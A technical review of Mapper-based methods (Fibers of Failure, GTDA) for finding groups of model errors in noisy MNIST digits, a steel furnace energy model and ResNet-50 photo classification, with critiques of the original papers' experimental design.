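Carlsson and colleagues divided each graph into groups with the community detection method in Ayasdi's software, using the probability of the true digit to weight the edges. They kept a group as a failure mode if it had at least 15 images and the network classified fewer than 99.05% of them correctly. Four of the graphs yielded 41 such groups each, and the fifth yielded 37. Both versions of the paper mention a total of 39, which matches none of these counts.

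Because the ten digits are kept apart, the figure of 41 amounts to about four groups per digit, not 41 different reasons for failing. The similar counts are also only weak evidence that the groups are stable, because any two of the five selections share about 12,000 of their 16,000 images.

The accuracy threshold is lenient, since a single mistake in a group of 15 to 105 images brings accuracy below 99.05%. Even so, the failure groups contained almost only noisy images, with an average of 10.4 clean images out of 4,937 per graph. About 62% of the noisy images in each selection fell into a failure group.

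Much of this apparent success in finding the noise comes from the lens. Mapper kept images apart when the model gave their true digits very different probabilities, and nearly all the images with a low probability were noisy. Each selection of 16,000 images contained about 4,760 noisy images that the model misread, close to the 4,927 noisy images in the failure groups.

The method did worse on clean images, which the paper does not mention. Each selection should contain about 76 of the 95 clean images that the network misread. Since the failure groups contained only about ten clean images, at least 85% of the mistakes on clean digits fell outside them. A group of only such mistakes would need 15 misread images of the same digit, and there were fewer than eight per digit on average. Using the true digit as a lens and requiring a minimum group size therefore hid most of the errors that the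 network makes in ordinary use.

### Three groups of misread 5s

Carlsson and colleagues looked at the digit 5 in one of the graphs to see what distinguishes the groups. The 5s formed two connected components, from which they selected four groups with roughly constant error. The network classified the 5s in group 50 well and those in groups 30, 40 and 47 badly. In all three failure groups, it gave 8 an average probability between 0.5 and 0.9. Group 30 was the only one of the three in which 5 still received a substantial probability. In group 40, the network also often suggested 2 or 3.

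They then searched for the neurons that behaved most differently in a failure group and in group 50, using the Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) statistic. For each value $x$, let $U(x)$ be the share of the first sample with a value of at most $x$, and $V(x)$ the same share for the second sample. The statistic is the largest gap between the two:

$$D = \sup_x |U(x) - V(x)|$$

Suppose a neuron has activations of 0, 0, 0, 1 and 2 on five misread 5s, and 1, 3, 3, 4 and 5 on five well-read 5s. All the misread images have an activation of at most 2, but only one in five of the well-read images does, so the gap at $x = 2$ is $1 - 0.2 = 0.8$. No other value of $x$ gives a larger gap, so $D = 0.8$. The statistic is 0 when the two samples have identical distributions and 1 when they do not overlap.

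Small samples can produce a large gap by chance. With sample sizes $n_1$ and $n_2$, the usual test treats the difference as significant if

$$D > c(\alpha)\sqrt{\frac{n_1 + n_2}{n_1 n_2}}$$

where $c(\alpha)$ is about 1.36 for a significance level of 5%. For two samples of five, this rough formula sets the bar at 0.86, so a gap of 0.8 is not enough. For two samples of 50, the bar is only 0.27. The article describes the p-value as the probability that both samples come from the same distribution, which is a common mistake. It is the probability of a gap at least as large as the observed one if they do.

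For each failure group, Carlsson and colleagues selected the five neurons with the highest KS statistics from a 128-neuron layer near the output. They computed saliency maps for each neuron's activation, rather than for the final prediction, and judged by eye which digit each neuron seemed to detect. Neurons 24 and 81 appeared to respond to features of a 5, and others to features of a 3 or an 8.

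Some saliency maps were completely blank. These neurons output zero whenever their combined input is negative, and a small change to any pixel then usually leaves the output at zero. A blank map therefore means that the neuron contributed nothing to the prediction. The table shows the share of blank maps in each group, with a dash where the neuron was not among the five selected for that group.

| Neuron | Digit it seems to detect | Group 30 | Group 40 | Group 47 |
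|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | 5 | 36.1% | 82.2% | 70.6% |
| 81 | 5 | 60.7% | 91.8% | 84.3% |
| 49 | 5 | – | – | 54.3% |
| 33 | not assigned | 26.2% | – | – |
| 89 | 3 | 0% | 0% | 0.5% |
| 99 | 3 | – | 4.1% | – |
| 119 | 8 | – | 17.9% | – |
| 122 | 8 | – | – | 3.6% |
| 124 | 8 | 8.2% | – | – |

In groups 40 and 47, the neurons that seem to detect a 5 were silent on most images, while those for 3 and 8 were nearly always active. In group 30, neurons 24 and 81 were silent less often, which fits the higher probability the network gave to 5 there. A written 5 has two open curves, and closing both produces an 8. In the saliency maps for the neurons associated with 8, noisy pixels that closed a loop in the 5 tended to stand out, so these pixels may be where the evidence for an 8 came from.

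This explanation is plausible, and the differences between the three failure groups support part of it. The comparison with group 50 is harder to interpret because the paper does not give the share of clean images in that group. Outside the failure groups as a whole, about 72% of images were clean. If most of the 5s in group 50 were clean, the KS statistic may have picked out neurons that react to noise in general, whether or not the network misclassifies the image. Comparing misclassified noisy 5s with correctly classified noisy 5s would remove this problem.

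The explanation about loops needs the same comparison. If a gap in a 5 is eight pixels wide and each pixel has a 25% chance of flipping, about 90% of images will have at least one flipped pixel in the gap, so many of the 5s that the network reads correctly must also have noise there. A direct test would erase only the noisy pixels in the gap and check whether the prediction changes from 8 to 5, then erase the same number of noisy pixels elsewhere for comparison. Carlsson and colleagues did not report such a test or raise any of these objections in their paper.

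### Correcting the predictions

The failure groups can also be used to change the network's answers. A new image has no known label, so it lacks values for two of the four lenses and can't be placed directly on the graph. Carlsson and colleagues instead trained a separate classifier for each failure group to recognise images that belong to it. They call these classifiers a correction layer, although they sit on top of the network and leave it unchanged.

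One version uses logistic regression. If $z$ is the list of numbers that describes an image, the classifier for group $g$ estimates the probability of membership as

$$P(g \mid z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w_g \cdot z + b_g)}}$$

Training adjusts the weights $w_g$ and the constant $b_g$ to separate the group from all the other images. If the correction layer assigns a new image to a group, it replaces the network's prediction with the true digit of that group. For example, if the network predicts 8 but the correction layer assigns the image to group 40, the corrected prediction is 5. If it doesn't assign the image to any group, the network's prediction is unchanged.

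For a model that predicts a quantity, the correction layer subtracts a group's average error from each prediction in the group. If the errors are 10, 12 and 14, subtracting 12 leaves errors of −2, 0 and 2. If the errors are −4, 16 and 18, subtracting their average of 10 improves two predictions but worsens the first, changing its error from −4 to −14. Carlsson and colleagues therefore recommend correcting only large errors that consistently go in the same direction. In their other example, a steel furnace, the corrections made little practical difference.

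For the digits, they tested the correction layer on the 4,000 images left out of each graph, about half of them clean. They also made 10,000 noisy images by adding fresh noise to the MNIST test digits. The preprint compares logistic regression with a linear support vector machine, which fits a boundary with as wide a margin as possible between a group and the rest, and naive Bayes, which treats the variables as independent of one another within each group. The article keeps only logistic regression.

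| | Accuracy on mixed images | Accuracy on new noisy images | Clean images among those corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network alone | 69.40% | 41.14% | – |
| With logistic regression | 75.45% | 59.57% | 0.21% |
| With support vector machine | 75.83% | 60.47% | 0.32% |
| With naive Bayes | 73.33% | 48.34% | 6.85% |

Using logistic regression raised accuracy on the new noisy images by 18.43 percentage points, removing about 31% of the network's errors. The support vector machine did slightly better. Both almost always left clean images alone, which matters because the network already classified those well.

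*MAPLE* (2026) also uses Mapper to make predictions, but it estimates class probabilities from the Mapper construction itself, whereas FiFa trains separate classifiers to recognise groups. It chooses the cover from the data by balancing the error from slices that are too coarse against the error from slices with too few points. The paper applies this method to Parkinson's disease and tumour severity, not to correcting an existing model.

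### New noise on the same digits

The 10,000 images in the final test had new noise, but they were made from the same MNIST test digits that Carlsson and colleagues had used to build the graphs and train the correction layer. Each training selection included about 80% of the first set of noisy images, so the classifiers had already trained on most of the handwritten digits in the final test, with different noise and with information about whether each image belonged to a failure group.

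The paper does not check whether this mattered, but the published results allow a rough check. None of the noisy images in the mixed test sets appeared in training, and no other noisy version of the same digit existed. Logistic regression raised accuracy on these test sets by 6.05 points. Since about half the images were noisy and almost all the corrections affected noisy images, accuracy on the noisy half rose by about 12 points. The table repeats the calculation for the other classifiers.

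| | Gain on noisy images in the mixed sets (estimated) | Gain on new noise over the same digits |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 12 points | 18 points |
| Support vector machine | 13 points | 19 points |
| Naive Bayes | 8 points | 7 points |

The two more flexible classifiers gained about six points more when they had already trained on a noisy version of the same handwritten digit. Naive Bayes, which has less capacity to memorise individual images, showed no such advantage. This suggests that part of the headline result comes from familiar handwriting, and that the corrected accuracy on noisy images of unfamiliar digits would be nearer 52% than 60%. The preprint also describes training new classifiers before the final test but does not say how many images they used, so extra training data may explain part of the difference too.

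Even the lower estimate is slightly biased in the method's favour, because Carlsson and colleagues chose the classifiers' settings by accuracy on the mixed test sets. A cleaner experiment would split the digits in half before adding noise, build the graph and classifiers from one half, and test them on the other.

Every test also used the same type and amount of noise, so Carlsson and colleagues did not check whether the correction layer helps with other corruptions, such as blur or rotation. Training on some corruptions can help little with others. When Mu and Gilmer continued training a network on 30 of 31 types of corruption, its accuracy on the type left out rose, on average, only from 90.4% to 91.7%.

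### What a fair comparison would need

The only baseline in either version of the paper is the uncorrected network, which was not trained on noisy images. The correction layer learned from them, because each selection of 16,000 images contained about 8,000 noisy ones with their true labels. A fair comparison would also train the network on those images.

Retraining on noisy images was already a known remedy. In *On Classification of Distorted Images with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, Zhou, Song and Cheung (2017) had tried both continued training and training from scratch on distorted MNIST digits. Carlsson and colleagues cite this paper on how noise harms classification, but they did not try either remedy in their own experiment.

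Mu and Gilmer found that continued training on their milder version of the noise raised accuracy from 95.20% to 98.72%, removing about 73% of the errors. The correction layer removed 31%, but on much heavier noise, so the two percentages do not show which approach is better. *A simple way to make neural networks robust against diverse image corruptions* (2020) also found that training with noise clearly improved accuracy on Mu and Gilmer's corrupted digits.

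In a more recent experiment with heavier noise, Tsybina, Tyukin and colleagues (2026), in *The Neuromorphic Supremacy*, trained several models on black-and-white versions of the MNIST digits. A plain convolutional network trained on clean images fell to chance once the noise level reached 0.15. Adding noise to the training images improved every model they tested. When they cleaned the images with a bilateral filter, which smooths an image while preserving its edges, the convolutional network performed about as well as more elaborate models that stayed above 80% accuracy up to a noise level of 0.3. Their networks and training sets differed from those in the FiFa experiment, but the result makes a standard image filter an obvious baseline.

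Carlsson and colleagues say they did not intend to modify the network. A correction that works from outside is useful, for instance, when retraining is expensive or someone else controls the model. Retraining is therefore a less direct competitor, but the correction still needs a baseline.

The most informative comparison would leave the network unchanged and omit the graph. Every failure group contains a single true digit, so a classifier that recognises the group of noisy 5s often misread as 8s has to distinguish them from noisy images of real 8s. In effect, it learns to read noisy digits. A single logistic regression could learn this directly from the same images and variables, with the ten digits as its classes instead of some 40 failure groups. If it matched the correction layer's accuracy, the improvement would come from the labelled noisy images and the extra training, not from Mapper.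 Neither version of the paper includes this comparison.

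## A steel furnace model, whose errors were explained but not corrected

In their 2020 article, Carlsson and colleagues applied FiFa to a model that predicts how much electricity a steel furnace will use for one batch of steel. Unlike a digit classifier, which is either right or wrong, a model that predicts a number is almost always wrong to some degree, and its prediction can be too high or too low.

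The furnace is an electric arc furnace, which melts scrap metal. Such furnaces made 28% of the world's steel between 2008 and 2017, and electricity supplies 40% to 66% of their energy input. The data came from Outokumpu's stainless steel mill in Avesta, Sweden.

The 2018 preprint mentioned a similar application, a model of the temperature in such furnaces. Carlsson and colleagues found groups of predictions that were consistently too high or too low by close to 100 °C. They reported that subtracting each group's average error improved the model significantly, but gave no figures. The 2020 article gives figures for the electricity model, and they are much less encouraging.

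### Errors with a sign

The network has 14 inputs: the total weight of material, the weight of each of seven categories of raw material, the amounts of propane and oxygen, two measures of how long the batch took, and the total delay. It has one hidden layer of 20 units. Carlsson and colleagues chose this design from 240 candidates after training each ten times, looking for accuracy that was high on average and varied little between runs.

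If $\hat{y}$ is the predicted consumption and $y$ the true consumption, the error is

$$e = \hat{y} - y$$

The error is positive for an overestimate and negative for an underestimate, and this sign matters when the error serves as a lens. Suppose the network overestimates one batch by 2,000 kWh and underestimates a similar one by 2,000 kWh. With the absolute error as the lens, both batches have the value 2,000 and can end up in the same node, where their signed errors average to zero. The signed error puts them at opposite ends of the lens. *Manifold* (2018), which describes a visual tool for diagnosing models, also uses the sign to place overestimates and underestimates on opposite sides of a plot.

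If nodes are coloured by average signed error, a node with a value near zero may contain accurate predictions or large errors that cancel out. Colouring the graph again by average absolute error distinguishes the two cases.

### Building the graph

Carlsson and colleagues built the graph from 9,533 batches, produced over about two years, and kept the next 2,384 for testing. They split the data by date because a model in use always predicts batches produced after the ones it was trained on. The lenses were the first principal component, the signed error and the true electricity consumption.

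The dissimilarity used many more variables than the network did, including the chemical composition of the material and the duration of each stage. The article gives the number as 48, but its list marks 67, of which 38 describe chemical composition. A variable such as "very rare delays" may be zero for most batches. Its interquartile range would then be zero, and scaling by that range would mean dividing by zero. The article does not explain how the software handled such variables, and it again omits the number of intervals and the overlap.

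The graph yielded 88 groups of at least 15 batches, which together contained 7,806 batches, or 82% of the data. For the digits, Carlsson and colleagues had kept only groups with reduced accuracy. Here they set no threshold on the error, so the 88 groups may include some that the network predicted well.

Using the true consumption as a lens creates a problem that the article does not discuss. Suppose ten batches have identical inputs and the network predicts 40,000 kWh for each. By chance, five use 39,000 kWh and five use 41,000. Mapper can sort them into one group with an error of +1,000 and another with an error of −1,000. Both groups look like consistent failures, but no model with the same inputs could tell them apart, and 40,000 is the best single prediction for all ten batches.

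The same effect appears on a larger scale. Accuracy in this kind of task is often measured by the coefficient of determination, $R^2$, which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for a model that always predicts the average. Suppose the true consumption equals the prediction plus random noise that is unrelated to it. The best straight-line estimate of the error, given the true consumption, is then

$$-(1 - R^2)(y - \bar{y})$$

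where $\bar{y}$ is the average consumption. With an $R^2$ of 0.5, a batch that uses 2,000 kWh more than average has an expected error of −1,000 kWh, even though nothing in the inputs could improve the prediction. Groups of batches with high consumption will therefore tend to look underestimated, and groups with low consumption will tend to look overestimated.

### When a group may correct a prediction

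As with the digits, Carlsson and colleagues trained a logistic regression classifier to recognise each group. They wanted to correct only large errors with a consistent sign.

Let $G$ be the average error of a group, and let $T$ be the average error of all the training batches that its classifier assigns to the group. These can differ because the classifier may miss some members and include batches from elsewhere. A classifier could correct predictions only if it met two conditions:

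- $T$ has the same sign as $G$.
- $|G - T| < |G|$.

The second condition makes sense if $T$ is the amount subtracted from each prediction. The group's average error then changes from $G$ to $G - T$, which must be closer to zero. If the average error is 2,160 kWh, for example, $T$ must lie between 0 and 4,320 kWh. Any $T$ in that range is positive, so the second condition implies the first.

The conditions do give some protection against groups created by noise. In the example of ten identical batches, a classifier that sees only the inputs must assign either all ten to a group or none of them. If it assigns all ten, their average error is zero, so $|G - T|$ equals $|G|$ and the correction is rejected.

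However, these conditions are weaker than the stated aim. They restrict only averages, so a group with errors of both signs can pass, and they don't require the average error to be large. Carlsson and colleagues also calculated $T$ from the batches they had used to train the classifiers. With dozens of variables and as few as 15 batches in a group, a classifier can learn accidental features of those batches, which would make $T$ closer to $G$ than it would be on new batches.

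### A small improvement

The table shows the results for the 2,384 later batches, with errors in kWh per batch.

| | Network alone | With correction |
|---|---|---|
| $R^2$ | 0.50 | 0.56 |
| Average error | −70 | −81 |
| Standard deviation of the error | 1,988 | 1,867 |
| Largest underestimate | 13,954 | 12,284 |
| Largest overestimate | 6,520 | 7,123 |

The standard deviation, which measures the errors' spread around their average, fell by 121 kWh, or 6%, but the average error moved slightly further from zero and the largest overestimate grew. Even this small improvement is probably slightly overstated, because Carlsson and colleagues again chose the classifiers' settings by their results on the test data.

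They concluded that the improvement had no practical value. They estimated that 121 kWh melts roughly 300 kg of scrap, which is within the plant's weighing error.

That comparison understates the statistical effect, because independent sources of error combine through their squares. Removing weighing noise with a standard deviation of 121 kWh would lower the overall figure from 1,988 to only about 1,984. Lowering it to 1,867 requires the removal of an independent component with a standard deviation of

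$$\sqrt{1988^2 - 1867^2} \approx 683 \text{ kWh}$$

At the same rate, this equals about 1.7 tonnes of scrap, so the correction may have captured something real about the furnace. But for an engineer planning the next batch, the typical error is still almost 1,900 kWh.

The correction may have achieved so little because noise caused part of the error in many of the groups, as described above. The groups may also have been less common in the later batches. At another furnace, according to *Modeling the Effect of Scrap on the Electrical Energy Consumption* (2020), the stock of some types of scrap can turn over in as little as a week, and the plant substitutes other types when its first choice runs out. The FiFa article gives neither the number of groups that met the conditions nor the number of test batches corrected, so it is hard to choose between these explanations.

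The source of the improvement is also uncertain. If the classifiers used the same variables as the graph, they had information about chemical composition that the network lacked. A second network trained on all those variables would show whether the groups contributed anything beyond the extra variables, but Carlsson and colleagues did not report one.

Subtracting a single number is also a crude correction if the relationship between inputs and consumption differs between groups. Separate local models are an alternative. *Topological Data Analysis in smart manufacturing* (2023) describes a system that builds a Mapper graph from one set of components, finds the nodes most similar to a new component, and uses them to select the most suitable prediction model for it. Local models make more sense when the relationship differs between branches of the data. In *MAPLE*'s simulations of that case,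 nodes along different branches contained different mixtures of outcomes. When one relationship held throughout, the outcomes changed more smoothly from node to node, which gives less reason to abandon a single model.

### Two raw materials

Inspecting the groups was more productive. Carlsson and colleagues picked four of the largest, two that the network overestimated and two that it underestimated. Together, the four groups contain 935 batches, about a tenth of the data.

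| Group | Batches | Average error (kWh per batch) |
|---|---|---|
| 1247 | 165 | +2,160 |
| 1250 | 213 | +2,350 |
| 1248 | 202 | −2,740 |
| 1252 | 355 | −2,970 |

Carlsson and colleagues compared each group with all the other batches, one variable at a time, using the KS statistic. The five variables that differed most in each group had KS values between 0.331 and 0.792. Two of the seven raw materials, labelled C and D in the article, were among the variables that best separated all four groups from the rest. Because the network had the weights of both materials as inputs, they concluded that it modelled the materials' effect on electricity consumption incorrectly.

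Chance alone would not produce such differences, since even for the smallest group a KS value above about 0.13 is significant at the 1% level. But Mapper had used the weights of C and D to decide which batches were similar, so each group was likely to differ from the rest in C and D whatever caused the errors. A more informative comparison would take all the batches with amounts of C and D similar to a group's, including those the network predicted well, and check whether their errors tend in the same direction. If they do not, something else about the batches in the group must explain the errors.

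Interpreting the list of variables also required someone who knew the furnace. One variable stood out, "effective energy", which is the plant's estimate of how much energy the process put to use. It was low in both overestimated groups and high in group 1252, which the network underestimated. The network did not have this variable as an input. A metallurgist can see that the pattern is plausible, since a batch that needs less energy than usual will use less electricity than the network expects. However, effective energy may not be an independent clue, because if the plant's estimate includes the electricity used, it partly repeats the error it is supposed to explain.

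Later work at the other furnace makes the suspicion about raw materials more credible. *Modeling the Effect of Scrap on the Electrical Energy Consumption* compares categorising scrap by the plant's own codes, by shape and by density. Models that used any of these categorisations predicted electricity consumption better than models that used none, and shape worked best. Heavy pieces raised the predicted consumption and thin sheets lowered it, which matched the engineers' experience. Thin pieces melt faster because they have more surface for their volume. A category such as C could therefore be hard to model if it mixes pieces of different shapes. The remedy would then be to split the category, because no fixed correction for C would work.

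That study did not examine materials C and D, and its furnace makes a different kind of steel. Leo Carlsson, the first author of the FiFa article, was also cautious in his doctoral thesis, *Applied Machine Learning in Steel Process Engineering* (2021). Engineers confirmed that a model had correctly captured the effects of three categories of scrap, but he concluded that more specific findings would require more accurate models, which would require much better data.

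### Errors on the training data

The digit graphs used images that the network had not trained on. For the furnace, Carlsson and colleagues built the graph from the same 9,533 batches they had used to train the furnace network. They used about a fifth of these only to decide when to stop training, and fitted the network's weights to the rest.

*Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness* (2025) recommends searching for groups of errors in separate validation data. Deep networks often fit their training data almost perfectly, so the few remaining mistakes reveal little about performance on new inputs. A failure that appears only on new inputs would be missing from the graph.

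This objection is weaker for the furnace model than for a large network. With 14 inputs and 20 hidden units, the model has only 321 adjustable numbers, far too few to memorise thousands of batches. After training, its predictions for the batches in group 1252 were still off by almost 3,000 kWh on average. Errors that remain after training suggest that the model is too simple, that it lacks relevant information, or that consumption varies for reasons nobody recorded.

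The 2,384 later batches could help to separate these possibilities. Carlsson and colleagues tested the correction on them but did not report whether the model also underestimated consumption for the later batches most similar to group 1252, or by how much. If those batches had an average error close to −3,000 kWh, the group would reflect a recurring weakness of the model. An average near zero would suggest that the lenses had mostly grouped batches with unusually high consumption.

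## Photographs sorted by ResNet-50, with wrong labels and ambiguous classes

Fibers of Failure never used more than four lenses at once. An image classifier can supply far more, because it gives every photograph a probability for each class and each probability can serve as a lens. Finding which classes the model confuses may require all of these lenses, but Meng Liu, Tamal Dey and David Gleich of Purdue University found that Mapper worked badly with so many. In *Topological structure of complex predictions* (preprint 2022, journal article 2023), instead of using Mapper's boxes, they repeatedly split a graph of neighbouring inputs. They called the method GTDA (graph-based topological data analysis) and its output a Reeb network. Building the network requires a model's embeddings and predictions, but not the true labels.

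### Too many boxes, too few photographs

Each extra lens multiplies the number of boxes in Mapper's cover, and ten lenses with ten intervals each already give ten billion. If the lenses are the probabilities of ten classes, most of these boxes are impossible, because the probabilities must add up to 1. Number the intervals from 0 to 9, so that interval $k$ starts at $k/10$. The starting points of a photograph's ten intervals cannot add up to more than 1. Leaving aside probabilities that fall exactly on a boundary, its ten interval numbers therefore add up to at most 9. Without overlap, the number of boxes that could contain a photograph is about

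$$\binom{19}{10} = 92{,}378$$

The ten-class experiment in the preprint used 13,394 photographs, so at least 85% of these boxes would be empty even if no two photographs shared one. In practice the photographs are spread much less evenly, because a confident classifier's probabilities are nearly all close to 0 or 1. Most photographs therefore fall into a few boxes, and the uncertain ones are scattered over the rest.

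*Statistical analysis of Mapper for stochastic and multivariate filters* states more generally that the number of boxes grows exponentially with the number of lenses, and that many boxes contain no data. The boxes also overlap, and *Multimapper* (2019) points out that with $n$ lenses, up to $2^n$ of them can meet at one point. With ten lenses, a photograph near such a point could belong to 1,024 boxes.

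In Liu and colleagues' trials, most Mapper graphs broke up into isolated nodes and tiny components. They did not use PCA to reduce the number of lenses, because a lens that mixes several classes no longer has a clear meaning. They also tried versions of Mapper that adapt to the density of the data or combine several resolutions, but these did not work either, and Liu and colleagues left the reason to later research.

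### How GTDA builds a Reeb network

GTDA starts from a graph that joins each input to its nearest neighbours. If the data already form a network, such as products that customers buy together, GTDA can use that network instead. For photographs, Liu and colleagues took embeddings of 2,048 numbers from ResNet-50, a widely used image classifier. They used PCA to reduce each embedding to 128 numbers, rescaled these to have equal variance, and scaled the whole embedding to length 1. They then joined each photograph to the five others at the smallest cosine distance.

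The next step smooths the predictions, so that neighbouring photographs do not differ too sharply. Let $P$ be a table of predicted probabilities with one row per photograph and one column per class. Starting from $P^{(0)} = P$, GTDA repeats the calculation

$$P^{(i+1)} = (1-\alpha)P + \alpha D^{-1} A P^{(i)}$$

The matrix $A$ records which photographs are neighbours, and $D$ records how many neighbours each one has, so $D^{-1}AP^{(i)}$ gives the average prediction among each photograph's neighbours. Suppose the model gives a photograph a probability of 0.9 for "gas pump", and its neighbours average 0.3. With $\alpha = 0.5$, the first step changes the value to $0.5 \times 0.9 + 0.5 \times 0.3 = 0.6$. Each step adds back half of the original prediction, so the smoothed value cannot drop below 0.45. After five or ten steps, GTDA rescales every column to run from 0 to 1 and uses the columns as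 lenses.

GTDA then splits the graph. For each connected piece, it finds the lens with the widest spread, which is the difference between the highest and lowest values in that piece. It cuts this range at the midpoint and extends the lower half slightly past it. With an overlap of 1%, a range from 0 to 1 becomes one interval from 0 to 0.505 and another from 0.5 to 1. Within each half, photographs that are still connected through the neighbour graph form a cluster, so the user does not have to choose a clustering algorithm or a cutoff. GTDA splits a piece again if it is above a size limit and its predictions still vary enough.

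Because GTDA chooses a new lens for every piece, it never creates a box for a combination of probabilities that no photograph has. Liu and colleagues demonstrate this on 1,000 artificial points arranged in a spiral and divided into three classes. The first split, along the first lens, produces an inner and an outer piece. GTDA then splits the inner piece along the third lens and the outer piece along the second, which gives seven pieces. There are 247 pieces by the time none has more than 20 points. Ordinary Mapper, run on the same predictions with five or ten intervals per lens, produced many isolated nodes and put most of one class into a few other nodes.

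Splitting alone also leaves many fragments, so GTDA finishes by merging. For two neighbouring photographs $i$ and $j$, it measures the largest difference between their smoothed predictions for any class $c$:

$$f(i, j) = \max_c |P_{ic} - P_{jc}|$$

GTDA merges each piece of five photographs or fewer into the piece that it can reach through the neighbour graph with the smallest $f$. The resulting pieces become the nodes of the Reeb network, and edges join overlapping nodes as in Mapper. If a connected component has five nodes or fewer, GTDA adds an edge from it to another component, again where $f$ is smallest. This resembles a standard way of building a minimum spanning tree, the set of edges with the smallest total weight that connects every node.

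The extra edges are weaker evidence of similarity than the others, because each joins two nodes that share no photographs and is based on a single pair of neighbours with similar predictions. Anyone following a path out of a failure group should therefore check which kind of edge it crosses.

The table lists the main settings, with the values for the photographs and for a second application to products on Amazon.

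| Setting | Effect | Photographs | Products |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size limit for splitting | A lower limit gives more, smaller nodes | 25 | 100 |
| Minimum spread for splitting | A higher minimum leaves large groups with uniform predictions whole | 0.001 | 0 |
| Overlap | More overlap gives more edges and larger components | 1% | 1% |
| Node size for merging | Nodes up to this size join another node | 5 | 5 |
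| Component size for merging | Components with up to this many nodes receive an extra edge | 5 | 5 |
| Weight on neighbours, $\alpha$ | A higher weight gives smoother lenses | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Smoothing steps | More steps spread predictions further | 10 | 5 |

Liu and colleagues suggest a size limit of 5% of the smallest class, which would be about 62 for the ten-class photographs and 27 for the products. They did not follow this rule, but adjusted the settings by looking at the resulting graphs. They report that a range of values gives useful results.

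Each node appears as a pie chart of its inputs' predicted classes, with larger charts for nodes that contain more inputs. A node with several colours, or a region where differently coloured nodes meet, shows where the model's predictions change from one class to another.

### Gas pumps, and cars labelled "cassette player"

ImageNet is a collection of more than a million photographs in 1,000 classes. Liu and colleagues began with Imagenette, a subset of ten classes that are easy to tell apart, including church, golf ball, gas pump and cassette player. They took a ResNet-50 already trained on ImageNet and retrained only its last layer, so that it chose among the ten classes. Imagenette divides its images into training and test sets differently from ImageNet, so the network could have already trained on some of the test images. To prevent this, they restored ImageNet's original division, which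 left 12,894 photographs for training and 500 for testing.

The Reeb network was inspected by placing photographs along its edges. Each half of an edge shows the images from one node that are closest to the other node. Where ResNet-50 predicted "gas pump", different regions of the network contained visibly different pumps. Church interiors lay in a different component from church exteriors. Photographs of golf balls formed groups showing one large ball, many small ones, a ball on grass or a person playing. Some of the "parachute" photographs showed only sky.

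A person can describe these subgroups, but the preprint reports no error rates for them, so it does not show that they are failure groups. The network may classify indoor and outdoor churches equally well.

One group inside the "gas pump" region contained seven photographs of cars labelled "cassette player". Purdue University explains that the pictures came from online sales listings with tags for the cars' stereo equipment, but this is only a conjecture in the preprint. Purdue also says the network mislabelled the cars, but the dataset's own labels were wrong. Imagenette has no class for cars, so the network could not have given a correct answer.

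Colouring the graph by error rate would probably not have exposed these photographs, because if the model has learned to answer "cassette player" for a car with that label, the answer counts as correct. When Liu and colleagues retrained the last layer 100 times, an average of only 1.3 of the seven photographs counted as errors. A node with all seven and 18 correctly classified photographs would therefore have an error rate of about 5%, which might be slightly above average for such easy classes but would hardly stand out. Someone reading the list of mistakes would find one or two of the cars and might take them for isolated cases.

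Looking at the images works better. ResNet-50's embeddings put the cars labelled "cassette player" close to photographs of gas pumps, some of which also have cars in them. A person browsing that region can notice the problem without an error rate.

Finding mislabelled images may not require a graph. *ChannelExplorer* (2025), which describes a tool for viewing a network's activations, reports a similar discovery from a scatter plot. Fifty photographs from the ImageNet class "tiger cat" formed two clusters in several late layers, and one cluster consisted of tigers. Both discoveries depended on embeddings that separated the mislabelled images from the rest of their class, and on a person who looked at the images.

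Liu and colleagues checked that their discovery was not specific to one training run. For each of the 100 retrained models, they counted how many of the seven cars lay in the same component, within a few steps of each other and near photographs from another class. All seven met these conditions for 74 models, six for another 22, and four or five for the remaining four. None of 10,000 random groups of seven photographs met the conditions.

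This test is less demanding than it looks. Retraining the last layer changes the predictions but should leave the embeddings unchanged, so all 100 Reeb networks presumably started from the same neighbour graph. Seven similar photographs are also far more likely to stay together than seven random ones. The results show that the cars reliably end up close together, but not how often someone who didn't already know about them would find them.

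A simpler search might also have found them. Without any splitting or merging, one could count how many of the five nearest neighbours of each photograph labelled "cassette player" have a different label. The preprint instead compares GTDA with influence functions, which estimate how strongly each training image affected a particular prediction. Each method produced a list of the 30 most confusing "cassette player" images, and GTDA did this by estimating errors from nearby training labels. Both lists contained images that looked confusing. Influence functions took almost four hours and GTDA about a minute.

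### When the model is right and the label is wrong

A wrong label can also make a correct answer count as an error, as when a photograph of a tiger is labeled "tiger cat" and the model answers "tiger". Several such photographs close together would look like a failure group.

*Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) shows how common bad labels can be among images that models get wrong. About half of the 10,980 images in ImageNet-Hard, a benchmark of difficult images, come from ImageNet, and the paper matched 5,646 of these to their originals in ImageNet's validation set. Raters in an earlier re-annotation project had rejected every class put to them for 39% of the matched images, compared with 6% of the whole validation set. Selecting images because models fail on them therefore also selects for bad labels. The same is likely to happen when someone selects high-error nodes from a Mapper graph, so the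 labels in those nodes need checking before anyone tries to explain the model's behaviour.

The rate of wrong labels depends on how one counts them. *Flaws of ImageNet, Computer Vision's Favourite Dataset* (2024), a review of earlier re-annotation projects, quotes an estimate of about 20% for the validation set. *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers* (2026) had trained annotators label every object they could see from the ImageNet classes. In the 625 classes it selected, about 5% of the images had no correct ImageNet label, and roughly 40% had more than one, so a single label for those images is incomplete even if it is accurate.

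### How well was ordinary Mapper set up?

Liu and colleagues also ran ordinary Mapper on the Imagenette photographs. Their lenses were the ten scores that ResNet-50 converts to probabilities, because the probabilities themselves would have been concentrated near 0 and 1. They divided each lens into ten intervals with 10% overlap and clustered the photographs in each box with DBSCAN, an algorithm that finds dense groups of points.

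The graph had ten large components, one for each class, without obvious subgroups or any sign of the mislabelled cars. About 28% of the photographs ended up in very small components or dropped out as noise, so the graph gave no information about them.

However, one of the settings effectively switched off the clustering. DBSCAN treats two points as neighbours if they lie within a chosen distance of each other, and Liu and colleagues set this distance to 3. They had also scaled every embedding to length 1, and for two embeddings $u$ and $v$ of length 1,

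$$\lVert u - v \rVert^2 = 2 - 2\,u \cdot v \le 4$$

The distance between two photographs therefore cannot exceed 2. With the cutoff at 3, every photograph in a box is a neighbour of every other. DBSCAN then returns the whole box as a single cluster or, if the box contains too few photographs, labels them all as noise.

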